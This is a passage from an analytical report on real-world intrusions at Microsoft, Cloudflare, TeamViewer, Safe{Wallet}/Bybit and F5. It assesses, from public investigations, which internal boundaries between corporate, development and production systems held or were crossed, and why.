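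Neither annual report's account of the attack confirms or withdraws the March assurance. In the 2024 report, Microsoft warned that it might still discover further effects. The same passage in the 2026 report omits that warning and states plainly that the group got into the repositories. The omission is slight evidence that nothing worse turned up. Microsoft published a final report after SolarWinds in 2021, but it does not seem to have published one on this intrusion.

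### Passwords in customers' email

Some of the secrets in the stolen mail belonged to Microsoft's customers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Microsoft and several US federal agencies had exchanged login credentials by email.

The best-documented result was at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up* (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024) reports that the group found a set of the department's credentials in the email and used it around January to enter a test environment in the department's Microsoft cloud account. The group stayed for one second, presumably to check that the credentials worked. *Russian hackers infiltrate Veterans Affairs via Microsoft account* (Perez, 2024) quotes the department's press secretary as saying that the group had not compromised any patient data.

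The department learned of the intrusion only in March, so Microsoft may not have known about it when it reported no evidence of access to customer environments. The March assurance can still be true, because the group used one customer's valid credentials to enter that customer's account, which does not require breaking into the cloud service.

On 2 April, CISA issued an emergency directive to civilian federal agencies, CISA's *ED 24-02*. It called the theft of their correspondence with Microsoft a "grave and unacceptable risk". Microsoft agreed to identify the stolen emails that contained agencies' secrets. Agencies that received such a list, or learned of a compromised secret some other way, had to:

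- deal immediately with any password, token or key that the group might have;
- reset the credentials in the applications concerned by 30 April, and switch off applications they no longer needed;
- search their login records for signs that someone had used the stolen credentials.

Every agency whose mail the group had taken also had to determine by 30 April what the messages contained and what harm their exposure could cause, whether or not they were known to contain secrets. CISA required progress reports on 8 April and 1 May, then weekly reports where compromised credentials remained.

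Later in April, CISA's Eric Goldstein told reporters that CISA knew of no agency whose production environment had been compromised through the exposed credentials. HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* lists the order among those CISA has since closed. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reports that CISA closed them after a review found their objectives had been met.

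Other customers were still learning about the theft that summer. Gorrivan and colleagues list the Peace Corps and the US Agency for Global Media, which runs government-funded news services. They also mention earlier reporting that more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities were exposed. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft built a secure system where customers could read the messages the group had taken.

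### Which boundaries held

The test environment is labelled "crossed" because it was a separate tenant and the group logged in to it. The group moved in an unusual direction, entering the test system from the internet and then reaching the corporate network from there. The executives' email is labelled "not separated" because it was part of the corporate network, although Microsoft presumably never meant a test application to be able to open it.

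The source repositories were probably "not separated" either. Microsoft explained after SolarWinds that it lets staff read much of one another's code, and in 2024 the group was able to open some of it with information from ordinary mailboxes. If the group used a secret that belonged to a more restricted system, "crossed" would be more accurate. The other internal systems are "not determined" because Microsoft has not identified them.

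The secrets clearly count as "leaked" because someone had copied them into email, and the group took them from there without having to break into the systems the secrets protected.

Microsoft's customer-facing services are labelled "held", but on the weakest grade of evidence, a statement Microsoft itself made while the attack was still going on. The group's behaviour supports the label, because it was still trying secrets and guessing passwords and had not left with the email it wanted. The outcome for production systems that customers don't use is "not determined".

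### How a secret gets past a network boundary

Network rules control which machines can connect to each other, but a password or key is a short piece of text that staff can copy into an email, a chat message or a program. If the payroll company's programmer emails a database password to a supplier's support desk, both companies' mail systems will contain a copy of it, even if the firewall around the database is working perfectly.

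Secrets in code cause the same problem. A programmer who types a password into a program also puts it in the source repository, where it can remain in the change history after someone deletes it from the current version. DigiNotar's intruder moved from a public web server to the office network over a connection the firewall allowed, using a password from a file on the web server.

In the SolarWinds campaign, the group also looked for secrets, but Microsoft found no working production credentials in the source code the intruders had seen. In 2024 the group found working secrets in email and got into source repositories and internal systems. The intrusions differed in other ways, but the secrets left in email clearly helped the group get beyond the mailboxes in 2024.

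A stolen secret is much less useful if the system also checks something else, such as whether the login comes from an approved machine. Microsoft's rules for staff who enter production require more than a password, so one stolen from an email would not be enough. That may be one reason the group did not reach the customer-facing services, though Microsoft has not said so. Programs are harder to protect this way than people, because many programs log in to other systems with only a stored key.

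Companies can also search for stray copies of their secrets and replace the secrets often, so that those in old messages no longer work. Microsoft now reports that its continuous clean-up covers about 99.5% of the sensitive data it detects in code and configuration files. The figure excludes any secrets the scanners miss and does not cover email, where Midnight Blizzard found the ones it used.

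## Cloudflare and TeamViewer: production systems that appear to have held

Midnight Blizzard got further into Microsoft by using secrets that nobody had replaced in time. In November 2023, the same month as the Microsoft break-in, an intruder used four unreplaced credentials to break into Cloudflare, an American company whose worldwide network carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites. The intruder read internal documents and probably copied source code, but apparently never got into that network. In June 2024 Midnight Blizzard broke into TeamViewer, a German maker of remote-access software, which reported that the group had not reached its production systems.

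Cloudflare and TeamViewer are the best documented cases of production systems holding. But both companies shut the intruder out within about a day of noticing, so isolation may not be the only reason the systems held.

### The credentials Cloudflare missed

The Cloudflare breach began at Okta, whose service lets employees log in to many systems with one account. In October 2023 a hacker got into Okta's customer support system and obtained files belonging to 134 customers, according to The Record's *Nation-state actor used stolen Okta credentials in Thanksgiving attack, Cloudflare says*. A Cloudflare employee's support ticket contained a session token. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports that the hacker used this token on 18 October to enter Cloudflare's section of Okta with administrator rights. Cloudflare noticed this more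 than 24 hours before Okta warned it, and said it had contained the attack before the hacker could establish lasting access.

Cloudflare then had thousands of exposed credentials to replace. It missed four because staff wrongly believed that nothing used them. The fullest account of what followed comes from three Cloudflare executives, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. They list the four as:

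- a token that gave an outside service, Moveworks, remote access to the Atlassian software on which Cloudflare ran its wiki, bug database and source repository;
- an account for another outside service, Smartsheet, with administrator rights over the bug database;
- an account for the source repository;
- an account for a separate environment on Amazon's cloud.

The last three were service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people, so the hardware security keys that Cloudflare's employees use to log in did not protect them.

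### From the wiki to the source code

The intruder began testing the credentials on 14 November, almost four weeks after the Okta breach.

| Date | What the intruder tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November | Logging in to Cloudflare's Okta system and its dashboard | Failed |
| 14 November | Entering the Amazon environment behind Cloudflare's app marketplace | Succeeded, but it had no access to the global network or customer data |
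| 15 November | Opening the wiki and bug database | Succeeded with the Moveworks token and Smartsheet account |
| 16 November | Creating an Atlassian account that looked like an employee's | Succeeded |
| 22 November | Installing remote-control software on the Atlassian server | Succeeded with the Smartsheet account's administrator rights |
| 22 November | Reaching a console server in São Paulo | Failed |
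| 22–23 November | Opening source repositories | Viewed 120 and packed up 76 |
| 23 November | Adding the Smartsheet account to an administrator group | Succeeded, but set off an alert two minutes later |

The alert came at 16:00 on Thanksgiving Day. In *Teamwork for Internet security* (Tomé, Bray and colleagues, 2024), Ranee Bray, chief of staff of Cloudflare's security team, said she was sure the intruder had chosen the holiday on purpose. The team disabled the Smartsheet account 35 minutes after the alert and the fake employee account 48 minutes later. The remote-control software stayed on the server until the next day. Cloudflare's last trace of the intruder dates from 10:44 on 24 November, just under 19 hours after the alert.

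Cloudflare took nine days to notice the intruder, though it then acted quickly. Prince and colleagues mention no alert when the intruder created the fake account or installed the remote-control software. If the intruder had not changed the administrator group, the intrusion might have gone on much longer.

### What the intruder wanted

The intruder searched the wiki for terms such as "remote access", "secret" and "token" and opened 202 of its 194,100 pages. In the bug database, the intruder opened 36 of about two million tickets, on subjects including replacing secrets, bypassing multi-factor login and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. Reading about the Okta response could have helped the intruder work out which stolen credentials might still be valid.

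The 76 repositories were almost all about backups, user identity, remote access and how Cloudflare configures and manages its network. Cloudflare found that the intruder had not gone after customer data and concluded that the goal was lasting, widespread access to its global network, which fits the choice of documents. The group that broke into Google in 2009 and the one that went through Microsoft's internal documents in 2021 had similar interests.

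Cloudflare could not confirm that the packed-up repositories had left its server, but decided to treat them as stolen. A few contained encrypted secrets, which Cloudflare replaced. It argued that its code is less valuable than that of firms that distribute software to users, and noted that it publishes much of its code anyway. Microsoft made a similar argument after the SolarWinds breach. The argument is less reassuring for code that shows how to manage the network the intruder was trying to enter.

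Cloudflare's wiki, bug database and source code count as "not separated" because they were everyday staff tools that the intruder could open from outside with two or three credentials stolen in the Okta breach. The marketplace environment counts as "crossed" because it was a separate system and the intruder got in. Its separation still limited the damage, because the intruder could not reach other systems from it.

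Cloudflare believes the intruder worked for a state, and says it reached this view with colleagues in industry and government. It has not named the state or published the evidence, so the attribution is weaker than for the Microsoft breaches.

### What kept the intruder out of the network

The attempt to access a console server in São Paulo was the closest the intruder is known to have come to Cloudflare's network. Engineers use console servers to control other machines in a data centre, often when the normal connection has failed. This one had access to a data centre that Cloudflare had not yet put into use, so an intruder who took it over might have been able to tamper with equipment before it joined the live network.

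Cloudflare had an access list to limit who could connect to the server but was not enforcing it, and Prince and colleagues say this is why the intruder could attempt to connect at all. Another control then blocked the intruder, probably a login that the stolen credentials could not complete, though Cloudflare does not say. A company relying only on that unenforced list would have let the intruder in.

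The intruder also tried and failed to reach Cloudflare's build system, release management system, network configuration, internal metrics and alerting systems. Cloudflare credits its access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys, but does not say which of them stopped which attempt, so it is unclear how much the network barriers contributed compared with the login checks. Cloudflare also sells security products based on the same approach, which gives it a commercial reason to praise these controls.

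Cloudflare's global network, customer databases, encryption keys and build system are all labelled "held". The label is better supported here than for Microsoft's customer-facing services in 2024, because Cloudflare reports failed attempts on several production systems. Those attempts show that the intruder wanted to get further and that something stopped them.

### The clean-up and CrowdStrike's findings

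Cloudflare went beyond checking its logs in case it had missed something. It put much of its technical staff on a single project, Code Red, from 27 November to 5 January. It replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 in all, examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder, and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network.

Cloudflare sent the equipment in the São Paulo data centre back to the manufacturers, whose specialists found no sign of tampering, but replaced it anyway. It also physically separated its test and staging systems, where engineers try out changes before release, which suggests that the earlier separation was weaker.

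As after the Google breach, the stolen documents and code stay useful to an attacker wherever the company has not changed the design.

CrowdStrike, the security firm that had also investigated SolarWinds, began its own investigation on 26 November. Cloudflare reports that CrowdStrike looked for signs that the intruder was still there, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, and agreed with Cloudflare on when the intruder left its last trace. This evidence falls in the second-highest grade in this report, and the searches during Code Red make it stronger than most accounts in that grade.

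Cloudflare's later statement to investors was more guarded than its account of the breach. In the filing, reprinted in Board Cybersecurity's *Cloudflare, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024), the company said that past incidents had not materially affected it, but that its security measures "have not always functioned as expected". Companies often include such warnings for legal reasons, but the four missed credentials and the unenforced access list are good examples of measures that failed in this way.

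### TeamViewer's three environments

TeamViewer's software lets people control a computer remotely. The company says people have installed it on more than 2.5 billion devices since the company was founded. A state group that took over the service, or inserted a backdoor into the software, might be able to reach many of those devices, much as the SolarWinds intruders reached customers through Orion.

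On 26 June 2024 TeamViewer's security team noticed suspicious behaviour by an ordinary employee's account. TeamViewer's bulletin (2024) dates the attack to the same day. The company attributed the activity to Midnight Blizzard after consulting outside specialists, but Help Net Security's *TeamViewer* notes that it did not say which evidence pointed to the group.

TeamViewer says it keeps "all servers, networks, and accounts strictly separate" between its corporate IT, its product environment, and the connectivity platform that links customers' devices. If so, neither the employee's stolen login nor a new account the group created in corporate IT would have worked outside it.

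The bulletin does not explain how TeamViewer's own engineers cross these boundaries, or whether they do it from the laptops they use for email. TeamViewer's *Overview of Technical and Organizational Measures* (2025), published nine months after the breach, describes one connection, from development to production. Programmers develop and test in an environment that is "logically separated" from production, which generally means that software settings, rather than separate hardware, keep the two apart. After a manager approves a change, the company moves the code into production with its version control software.

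An intruder with a programmer's account might try to send altered code along this route. In its first statement, TeamViewer called corporate IT "completely independent" of the product environment, which would be an exaggeration if its programmers work from corporate IT.

### What the group took

On 30 June TeamViewer reported that the group had copied employees' names, work contact details and encrypted corporate IT passwords from the staff directory. Intruders can crack such passwords and log in as other employees, as they did at several victims of Operation Aurora. TeamViewer said that it had dealt with this risk with Microsoft's help and tightened its login procedures.

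TeamViewer also began to rebuild its corporate IT "towards a fully trusted state". This may have been a precaution, but it suggests that the company was not sure it could find everything the group had touched there.

In its closing statement on 4 July, eight days after the discovery, TeamViewer said it had exhausted all relevant lines of investigation and that the group had not touched the product environment, the connectivity platform or any customer data. It based this on its work with Microsoft, but did not say which systems or records Microsoft had examined.

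BornCity's *TeamViewer says in a final report* (2024) notes that TeamViewer's statement does not explain how the group got into the corporate network. A company spokesperson did not answer several questions about what the group had accessed, according to The Record's *TeamViewer says Russia’s ‘Cozy Bear’ hackers attacked corporate IT system*. Before the investigation ended, the security firm NCC Group advised customers to remove the software until more was known.

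Cloudflare's experience is a reason to be cautious about early assurances. In October 2023 it announced, probably honestly, that it had contained the Okta attack, but the following month an intruder used credentials it had missed. TeamViewer repeated its conclusion, uncorrected, in its results at the end of July.

TeamViewer's staff directory and passwords count as "not separated". Its product environment, connectivity platform and customer data count as "held", but on weaker evidence than at Cloudflare. TeamViewer names Microsoft as its partner, but it gives far less detail than Cloudflare and reports no attempt by the group to leave corporate IT. The outcome for source code is "not determined" because the bulletin does not mention it or say where the company keeps it.

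### Separation or quick removal

Help Net Security credited network segmentation with hampering the attack on TeamViewer. The company gave at least as much credit to its quick response. In its half-year results, TeamViewer (2024) said its investment in security was paying off and that it had quickly detected, investigated and fixed the incident. It added that the attack had stayed within corporate IT.

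TeamViewer's quick response, rather than the separation of its systems, could explain the outcome. If the group arrived on 26 June and TeamViewer blocked it that day, the group may have had time only to copy the directory, and even a badly protected product environment might have escaped compromise.

The DigiNotar breach shows how much these labels can depend on when the intruder is removed. The intruder took two weeks to reach the certificate servers. If DigiNotar had removed the intruder on the tenth day, investigators would have found no entry to those servers, and the boundary would count as "held" even though the firewall was just as weak.

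Quick removal explains less at Cloudflare. It could have prevented further attempts, but the intruder had already tried several production systems and got into none of them, so Cloudflare's barriers must have helped. They were not tested for long, however. The intruder spent the first days reading documents, largely paused until 22 November, and tried to spread from the Atlassian server only after installing the remote-control software that day. Cloudflare removed the intruder about two days later.

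An American government test suggests what intruders might have achieved with more time. In 2022, at the invitation of a large infrastructure operator, a CISA team spent three months playing the part of an attacker (CISA, 2023). Although the operator had divided its network into segments, the team moved between sites and reached computers next to two sensitive systems without ever being noticed. A multi-factor login kept the team out of one system, and it ran out of time to look for a way around the login. It had a plan for entering the other system that CISA considered viable, but this phase of the test ended before the team could carry it out.

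The operator was not a technology firm, and the untested plan might have failed. But if the team was right, the barriers had only delayed the team. A state group can usually wait longer than three months, unless someone finds it.

An earlier breach at TeamViewer supports the same conclusion. SecurityWeek's *TeamViewer Confirms It Was Hacked in 2016* reports that the company detected an intrusion, probably from China, in autumn 2016. Der Spiegel reported that the hackers had been in the network since 2014, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cyberspies Breached TeamViewer in 2016* (2019). Beyond Identity's *TeamViewer Confirms Undisclosed Breach From 2016* reports that they had access to source code, although TeamViewer found no evidence that they had stolen or altered it.

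The hackers who were inside TeamViewer for up to two years reached its source code, while the group it stopped in 2024 is known to have reached only the staff directory. TeamViewer overhauled its systems after the first intrusion, so better separation may also explain part of the difference. The company kept the first intrusion secret because, it said, it had found no harm to users. Der Spiegel revealed it in 2019.

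Separation and quick removal also depend on each other. A barrier that takes an intruder three weeks to cross is enough if the company finds the intruder in ten days, but not if the company takes three months. Barriers can also help with detection, because an intruder who has to keep trying logins and changing permissions creates more activity to detect. At Cloudflare, a change of permissions finally set off the alert.

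An alert helps only if someone acts on it. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another test, in which the organisation found signs of the testers' first activity but failed to act promptly. The testers went on to take over the organisation's central account system and several of its sensitive systems.

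## Safe{Wallet}, 2025: from a developer's machine to live cloud systems

The intruder at Cloudflare started in everyday staff tools and never got into the company's live network. In February 2025, North Korean hackers started closer to production at Safe{Wallet}, whose software lets groups of people jointly approve cryptocurrency payments. They took over the laptop of a developer with special access to Safe's live cloud systems and were inside by the next day. Sixteen days later, they used those systems to steal about $1.5 billion from one customer, the Dubai-based exchange Bybit.

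The attribution to North Korea is strong. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), published five days after the theft, blames an operation it calls TraderTraitor. The security firm Mandiant, which Safe hired to investigate, named the same group.

### How Bybit approved a transfer

The money was stolen from a Bybit cold wallet, which stays offline except when its owner moves funds. The wallet was a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, that released money only when enough authorised people had signed. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, Bybit required at least three signers. Each had a separate key, so a thief could not move funds with just one.

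The signers reviewed and approved transfers on Safe's website. Their browsers downloaded and ran the site's code from storage in Safe's account on AWS, Amazon's cloud. Anyone who could replace those files could change what the signers saw and what they signed.

### Sixteen days in the cloud account

*Bit ByBit*, the security company Elastic's reconstruction of the attack, gives a chronology based on the published investigations. The table adds the control the attackers had to get past at each step.

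| Date | What the intruders did | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Tricked the developer into running a malicious program | None known | They controlled the laptop |
| 5 February | Entered Safe's AWS account with the developer's session token | Multi-factor login | No obstacle, because the developer had already logged in |
| 5 February | Tried to register their own multi-factor device | Restrictions on new devices | Failed |
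| 5–17 February | Explored the AWS account | New multi-factor login every 12 hours | They kept their access |
| 19 February | Replaced code on the live website | Review by several colleagues | They went around it |
| 21 February | Presented Bybit's signers with a disguised transaction | At least three signatures | The signers approved it |

Two minutes after the theft, the intruders put clean files back on the website. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that they also removed their malware from the laptop and cleared its command history.

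The evidence is good despite this clean-up. Safe hired Mandiant, and Bybit hired Sygnia and Verichains. Investigators on both sides traced the attack to Safe's systems, although each company would have preferred the other to be at fault. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that Sygnia found the altered code stored in the browsers of all three signers. A public web archive, which neither company controls, also saved the website on 19 February, once before the change and once after.

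### Why multi-factor login did not stop them

Safe had several of the controls that security agencies recommend. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that only a few developers had privileged access and that they had to repeat the multi-factor login every 12 hours. A stolen password alone would not have let the intruders in.

But multi-factor login checks a person only at the start of a session. The intruders used malware on the laptop to take the session token that AWS had issued after the developer passed the check. AWS accepted the token because it was genuine.

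The intruders tried to register their own device, which would have let them start new sessions whenever they liked. The attempt failed, so they depended on the developer's sessions and timed their activity to fit the developer's schedule, which also made them harder to notice.

The 12-hour limit shortened the life of each token but did not end the intrusion. The intruders presumably took a new token each time the developer logged in again. Investigators found traffic to the intruders' control server from inside AWS on 17 February, so the intruders may not have needed tokens towards the end. A one-hour limit would have inconvenienced them more, but malware on the laptop could still have taken a token from every new session.

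Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* (2025) describes a theft by the same group from an unnamed AWS customer that may well be Safe. The intruders found long-term access keys on an employee's computer, but the customer's rules allowed sensitive actions only with temporary credentials, which required a multi-factor device. Another rule stopped them from adding a new device without approval from an existing one. They probably then stole the employee's session cookies, and used that access to replace code on a website. The details closely match the Safe breach, although Google puts the loss at "several million dollars", far below Bybit's.

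If this was Safe, its login rules blocked the intruders more than once. The rules did not protect a session already open on a computer the intruders controlled.

Checking where requests came from might have helped more. The developer used a Mac, but the intruders used the developer's account through a commercial VPN, from a machine that reported running Kali Linux, a system made for security testing. If AWS had accepted production requests only from approved machines, the token would not have worked on the intruders' own computer. They could still have tried sending requests through the infected laptop.

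A separate workstation that ran only approved software would have stopped the developer from installing the malicious program, which posed as a stock-investment simulator. If staff manage production from the laptop they use for everything else, production's isolation depends on the security of that laptop and the sessions open on it.

### Going around the review

According to CryptoSlate, Safe managed its source code separately from its infrastructure, and several colleagues had to review a change before it reached production. The intruders avoided both safeguards because they did not change the source code. Distrust, a security firm, quotes Sygnia's finding that they modified files directly in the storage behind the live website. Distrust considers this and the compromise of the laptop the two main causes of the breach.

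Reviewers who checked every line of the source repository would therefore have missed the change, as they would have at SolarWinds. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers found no vulnerability in the website's source code or in Safe's smart contracts.

A review rule protects production only if staff cannot change production any other way. The developer's session evidently allowed changes to live files without a colleague's approval, but the exact permissions are not public. Safe may have granted this access for emergencies or never removed it.

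The payroll company could close this route by letting only its release system write to the live website, and only after a second person approves the release. It could also compare the live files with the approved version, using the same kind of digest that SolarWinds uses to compare builds. At Safe, the altered code was live for two days, so even an hourly check could have found it, provided the intruders could not switch the check off.

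### Three signatures and one website

The altered code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, so Safe's other customers would have seen nothing unusual. MSMT, an 11-government team that monitors sanctions on North Korea, reports that the intruders had examined the wallet earlier that month.

Bybit's signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) explains that they were actually approving an instruction to replace the wallet's program with one the attackers controlled. The attackers did not break the cryptography or steal a signer's key.

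Requiring three signatures protects against one careless or dishonest signer, but all three signers relied on the same website to see what they were signing. A single change to the site deceived all of them. More signers would have helped only if at least one had checked the transaction another way, for example with a separate program that decoded the data. European payment rules address a similar problem by tying a customer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, so that changing either invalidates the code.

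Safe's live cloud environment counts as "crossed". So does Bybit's wallet, because the attackers obtained signatures from its keys without taking them, as they did with DigiNotar's active keys. Sygnia and Verichains found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure, but it does not count as "held" because there is no sign that the attackers were ever in Bybit's corporate network.

### Other North Korean intrusions

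TraderTraitor had used another wallet company to reach an exchange before it used Safe. MSMT reports that in 2024 a member of the group posed as a recruiter and sent a fake job test to an employee of Ginco, a Japanese wallet provider. The test compromised the employee's device and gave the group access to Ginco's internal network. In May of that year the group altered transaction requests from DMM Bitcoin and stole about $308 million from the exchange, which later closed.

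MSMT also blames the group for a theft of about $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX in July 2024, through another provider, Liminal. That case is less certain. Investigators found no evidence that the signers' three devices were compromised, but security researchers have only speculated that someone altered the requests before they were signed.

Google Cloud describes another theft, between mid-2024 and early 2025, at an organisation that used its cloud. The intruders used credentials from an employee's computer to explore the cloud account and found the machines that handled cryptocurrency transactions. Multi-factor login blocked them at first, and the legitimate users did not approve the login requests that the intruders triggered. The intruders then discovered that the employee's account had administrator rights. They turned off the multi-factor requirement, entered the machines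 and turned the requirement back on to avoid detection. The organisation had given one account both access to production and the right to turn off the login check that protected it.

Google Cloud's 2026 *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a later case in which the same group moved from an employee's personal device to a work device and then into the cloud. The 3CX breach also began on a personal computer. Google Cloud adds that the group broke out of containers, which separate programs on the same machine. These containers had extra privileges, which make escape easier. Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* reports that the intruders changed account controls to get into valuable user accounts and financial systems, and stole millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

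Google does not name the organisation in either case, so outsiders cannot check its accounts against the victims' own. Still, the accounts suggest that the Safe breach was not a one-off, because in every cloud theft Google describes, the group reached live systems by first taking over an employee's computer.

### Changing a service and copying from it

An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave an environment in a given time, would not have affected the theft. The intruders at Safe only had to upload some altered website files, which involved very little data, and the money then left from Bybit's wallet rather than from Safe's systems.

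Someone who wants to copy a large asset has to get all of it out:

time needed = size of the asset ÷ transfer rate

Suppose the payroll company's records fill one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An intruder could copy them in one 12-hour session at a steady rate of about 23 megabytes a second, which a fast office connection can handle. If the company limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the copy takes 100 days. In 16 days, the time the intruders had at Safe, an intruder would get 160 gigabytes, or 16% of the records. That could still be a serious loss, since each payroll record is useful by itself, but the same fraction of an asset that works only when complete might be worth little.

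Copying is also easier because the intruder needs permission only to read the asset and does not have to understand it. At Safe, the intruders needed permission to change live files, and their code had to alter the right transaction without breaking the website or alerting the signers. They spent about two weeks in the AWS account before they made the change.

The breach therefore shows that a stolen session can be enough to tamper with production, but not whether intruders could have taken something large unnoticed. It does suggest that intruders who steal the session of someone able to raise an egress limit could raise it themselves, just as they turned off multi-factor login at Google's customer. The payroll company would need to have different people, on different machines, control the limit.

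### Safe's repairs

By 28 February, a week after the theft, Safe had rebuilt and reconfigured all its infrastructure, replaced every credential and begun to restore its service in stages. Safe said these measures fully eliminated the route the attackers had used, a confident claim given that its investigation was still under way. Replacing the credentials would at least have ended any stolen sessions that depended on them.

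Four Pillars lists further changes, including tighter limits on external access, more real-time monitoring and better detection of malicious transactions. Safe also announced Safe Utils, an additional tool for verifying transactions, and a version of its website hosted on IPFS, a file-sharing network in which a file's address depends on its contents. An altered file has a different address, so an intruder can't replace the code behind an address that signers already know to be genuine.

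If another developer's laptop were compromised, the verification tool and the IPFS version would help only the customers who use them, because those customers would not have to rely entirely on Safe's live storage. Safe's statement of 28 February does not mention separate workstations for production, so it is unclear whether its developers still manage live systems from the same machines they use to download other people's code.

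## F5, 2025: source code and unpatched flaws

State hackers spent a long time in the systems where engineers at F5, an American networking company, write code and track faults. They copied part of the source code of BIG-IP, F5's main product, and details of flaws that the company had not yet fixed. F5 has found no sign that they reached its live services, whereas the intruders at Safe{Wallet} used a developer's session to change a live website.

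### What BIG-IP does

Large organisations place F5's BIG-IP between the internet and their applications. If the payroll company used BIG-IP, every customer's login would pass through it on the way to the servers. BIG-IP divides the traffic among the servers and screens out attacks. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that F5's customers include 85% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. According to F5's *Securing our code with frontier AI* (2026), all 15 US executive departments also use its equipment.

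A state that took over one of these devices might be able to watch or alter its traffic or shut it down. It would usually need a software flaw to get in. F5's internal records describe flaws that its engineers know about but have not yet fixed, so a thief who reads them can attack customers who have no update to install. That advantage lasts until F5 releases a fix and customers apply it. The source code stays useful longer, because the thief can keep searching it for flaws that F5 hasn't found.

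### Discovery and disclosure

F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing with the US securities regulator, dates the discovery of the breach to 9 August 2025. On 12 September the Justice Department allowed F5 to delay telling the public, which The Stack reports was on national security grounds. F5 disclosed the breach on 15 October and released fixes for more than 40 flaws the same day. CISA ordered federal agencies to find and update their F5 products by 22 October.

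F5 said only that the group had "long-term, persistent access". People F5 had briefed told reporters anonymously that the group broke in during late 2023 through F5 software that the company had left exposed to the internet, against its own guidelines for customers. One of them said the group then moved into F5's virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share hardware, and went almost silent for more than a year.

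That person said hackers typically do this to outlast a victim's logs, which many companies delete after about a year. If F5 also deleted its logs after a year, those it had in August 2025 went back only to about August 2024 and missed the break-in and the months after it. F5 has not said how long it kept its logs. In F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), its security chief, Christopher Burger, qualified one of the company's assurances as "based on our investigation of available logs".

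### Who was behind it

F5 blamed a state but did not name it. Companies have a reason to blame states, since being breached by a foreign intelligence service is less embarrassing than being breached by an amateur. But there is other evidence in this case, as CISA's emergency directive, summarised in Lockheed Martin's *Mitigate Risk of Compromise on F5 Devices* (2025), also calls the intruder "nation-state affiliated".

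People familiar with the matter said that Chinese state-backed hackers were responsible and had used malware called Brickstorm. A Chinese official called the accusation groundless. Mandiant, one of the firms F5 hired, links Brickstorm to a suspected Chinese espionage group. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that, according to Mandiant, the group steals source code from technology companies, looks for bugs in it, and uses them to break into those companies' customers. The evidence that a state was responsible is fairly strong, but the evidence that it was China is weaker because it rests on anonymous sources and on malware that another group might have obtained.

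### What the group took and what F5 said was untouched

The group had access to the BIG-IP development environment and a knowledge platform where engineers keep technical information. Beazley Security (2025) lists design documents, internal test cases and crash dumps among the stolen files, along with the source code and vulnerability reports. Crash dumps can contain secrets, as Microsoft had to consider after the theft of its signing key, but Beazley Security was more concerned that F5's dumps show how the software behaves when it fails.

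Some files from the knowledge platform also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. Burger said the customer data was mainly internal notes about dealings with customers, which engineers used for troubleshooting and bug fixes. F5 found no evidence that the group had accessed its support case system, but the notes contained some of the same kind of information.

The security firms NCC Group and IOActive reviewed F5's claim that nobody had tampered with its code or build process. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes that Mandiant and CrowdStrike were among the investigators who found no sign of access to F5's customer, finance and support systems. F5 did not name any outside firm that checked its statements about its cloud services or NGINX, its web server software.

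| Asset | F5's statement | Outside firms | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-IP source code and details of unfixed flaws | The group copied part of the code and some of the details | Not needed, since F5 admits the loss | Not determined |
| Knowledge platform, including notes on customers | The group copied files | Not needed, since F5 admits the loss | Not determined |
| Build and release systems | No evidence of modification | NCC Group, IOActive | Not determined |
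| Customer database, finance, support cases and iHealth, a diagnostic service | No evidence of access | Mandiant, CrowdStrike | Held |
| NGINX source code and development environment | No evidence of access or modification | None named | Held |
| Distributed Cloud Services and Silverline, F5's live services | No evidence of access or modification | None named | Held |

F5 said it had no evidence that the group had "accessed or modified" NGINX or the cloud services, but its statement about the build systems covered only modification. The group may have looked around the build systems without changing anything, as the SolarWinds intruders did for months before they altered Orion, so those systems do not count as "held".

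There is still good evidence that the group did not alter BIG-IP. 76 NCC Group consultants spent 551 person-days on the source code, and the firm also reviewed parts of the build process. A reviewer can find a back door in the code even if the logs from the time are gone. But NCC Group examined only the code and the parts of the build process that F5 had chosen as critical.

The three "held" labels are less certain because they depend more on logs. The one for NGINX is the weakest, because much of its code is public and the group may never have tried to reach it.

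In October 2025, F5 also replaced the keys it uses to sign its software. It has not reported that anyone stole the old keys, and the replacement may have been a precaution. The Stack noted that it was unclear why F5 had waited two months after discovering the breach to replace them. A thief with an old key could have signed a malicious file that devices running older software would accept as F5's. The outcome for the keys is "not determined".

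### The boundary F5 has not described

F5 has not published whether or how it separated its development systems from its corporate network. The code theft could therefore count as either "crossed" or "not separated", so the table gives no firmer label.

The few clues suggest that the barriers were weak, at least in places. Burger wrote that F5's controls were "uneven". According to *F5 data breach* (2025), the company responded by tightening access controls, improving its network security architecture and hardening the development environment. It also installed CrowdStrike's monitoring software on the BIG-IP devices at the edge of its corporate network. If the anonymous account is right, the group entered through such a device.

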